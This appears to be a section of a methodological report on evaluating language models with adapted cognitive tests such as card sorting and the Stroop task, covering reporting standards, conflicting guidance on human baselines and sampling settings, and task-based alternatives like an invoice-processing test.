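Two papers by de Langis and colleagues show why the details of a card-sorting test matter. In their 2025 paper, six models sorted 27% to 44% of the cards correctly and made perseverative errors on 31% to 50%. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, their later paper, the same models sorted 12% to 32% correctly with the basic instructions and made perseverative errors on 2% to 9%. The models are downloadable and don't change, so the difference presumably comes from the prompts, the settings or how the researchers counted errors. Someone who read only the first paper would think the models keep using old rules much more often than someone who read only the second.

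| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and test dates | Providers can change a model without changing its name |
| Reasoning, tools, memory features and randomness settings | Each can change the score |
| All prompts, including abandoned ones | Readers can see whether the researchers chose a favourable wording |
| Raw outputs and scoring rules | Others can recount the errors |
| Errors by type and position | Reading a word differs from misjudging a colour, and a late failure from an early one |
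| Number of lists and the correlation within them | Readers can check the intervals |
| Human results on the same images and instructions | Adapting the test may have made it easier or harder |

A report should give the date of each test, partly because publication is slow. PNAS Nexus illustrated its June 2026 press release with a January 2025 conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A report should also identify the model behind each figure. Neuroscience News says that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 fell to nearly 0% on mismatched words in mixed lists, but the journal's summary on the same page gives figures only for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and describes the newer models' results as "similar".

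### Where the guidance conflicts

Ivanova recommends testing people and models under the same conditions by default, and justifying any departure. If people can do a task without examples, a model with human-level ability should be able to as well. But Hu and Lewis found that a human-style practice round made their best model worse at 3-back, so the same procedure isn't always equally fair to people and models. De Langis and colleagues left reasoning models out of their 2025 study partly because people doing the tasks get no time to deliberate, but they included such models in their later paper. The simplest solution for the colour-naming test is to run it with and without written reasoning and report both scores.

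The advice on human data conflicts too. Ivanova wants researchers to test people on the exact items and wording given to the model. Lin also requires evidence of measurement invariance before interpreting a difference between human and model scores, which a study of one model can't provide. Human data would still be worth collecting, because they show whether people can do the adapted test and whether it still produces interference.

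Researchers also disagree about whether to switch off the randomness in a model's answers. Hou's group did so, making each model give its most probable output, which makes results easier to reproduce. Miller advises against changing the randomness setting unless the researcher wants to study that setting. With randomness off, a model that had a 60% chance of naming a colour correctly would always get it right, while one that had a 40% chance would always get it wrong. Lin adds that even with randomness off, a commercial model can answer differently from one request to the next.

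Few studies could follow all of this advice. Lin's full procedure includes expert review of the items, repeated runs, parallel versions of the test and comparisons with other measures, and some of the recommended statistical methods need about twenty models. Lin says that results from fewer than five models should be used only to describe those models. About a third of the benchmark articles Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline. Bean and colleagues accept that some benchmarks won't meet every item on their checklist, and suggest publishing the completed checklist with a reason for each omission.

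If the model fails the ordinary list, a small study of colour naming could leave out the changed rule, which mainly tests whether a pass depends on a familiar procedure. The study should still include the X strings, the single words and the different wordings, because they take little effort to run and a low score has too many possible explanations without them.

### Building a test from the work itself

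Sühr and colleagues would abandon human tests altogether. They compare giving a personality test to a model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. They want researchers to find out how models differ from one another and build tests around those differences. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) also argues against reusing human tests, because developers who know the tasks can program the solutions into a system. It recommends using what psychologists know about test design to create new tests for AI.

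The comparison to measuring a robot's heart rate is weaker for following instructions than for personality, because a model does receive instructions and anyone can check whether it follows them. Even so, testing an agent on office work would be a better way to learn how it will handle that work than giving it a coloured-word (Stroop) task.

For example, a researcher could tell an agent to copy payment dates from 200 invoices, using the date in the text and ignoring the one in the heading. The two dates would match on some invoices and differ on others, and some invoices would have no date in the heading. Repeating the instruction every 20 invoices would show whether the agent was forgetting it. This task keeps the logic of the Stroop test, but failures would have an obvious practical meaning. The test of scheduling agents whose tools stopped working adapted card sorting in a similar way.

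Realistic tests can be very expensive. For one test cited by Bowyer and colleagues, law students labelled 510 legal contracts and lawyers checked them, at an estimated cost of $2 million. Another needed more than 60 mathematicians to produce about 300 problems. High costs lead to small tests, which give imprecise scores. One benchmark has only 75 machine-learning competitions, so a model that succeeded at half of them would have a 95% interval of about 11 points either side. Cost may be why fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. A program could generate invoices cheaply, but they would lack much of the mess of real ones.

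A new test also lacks the decades of human results from which researchers know what a typical Stroop score is. Building a test for models doesn't make it valid. Most of the benchmarks in Bean's review didn't use human exams, yet only about half of the articles gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how a test can stay valid while models change so quickly.

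They also accept that a benchmark can rank models usefully without measuring any underlying trait. Such a ranking may be enough for a company choosing an agent to process invoices. The company would need a measure of a broader construct, such as goal maintenance, only if it wanted to predict how the agent would do at other kinds of work.
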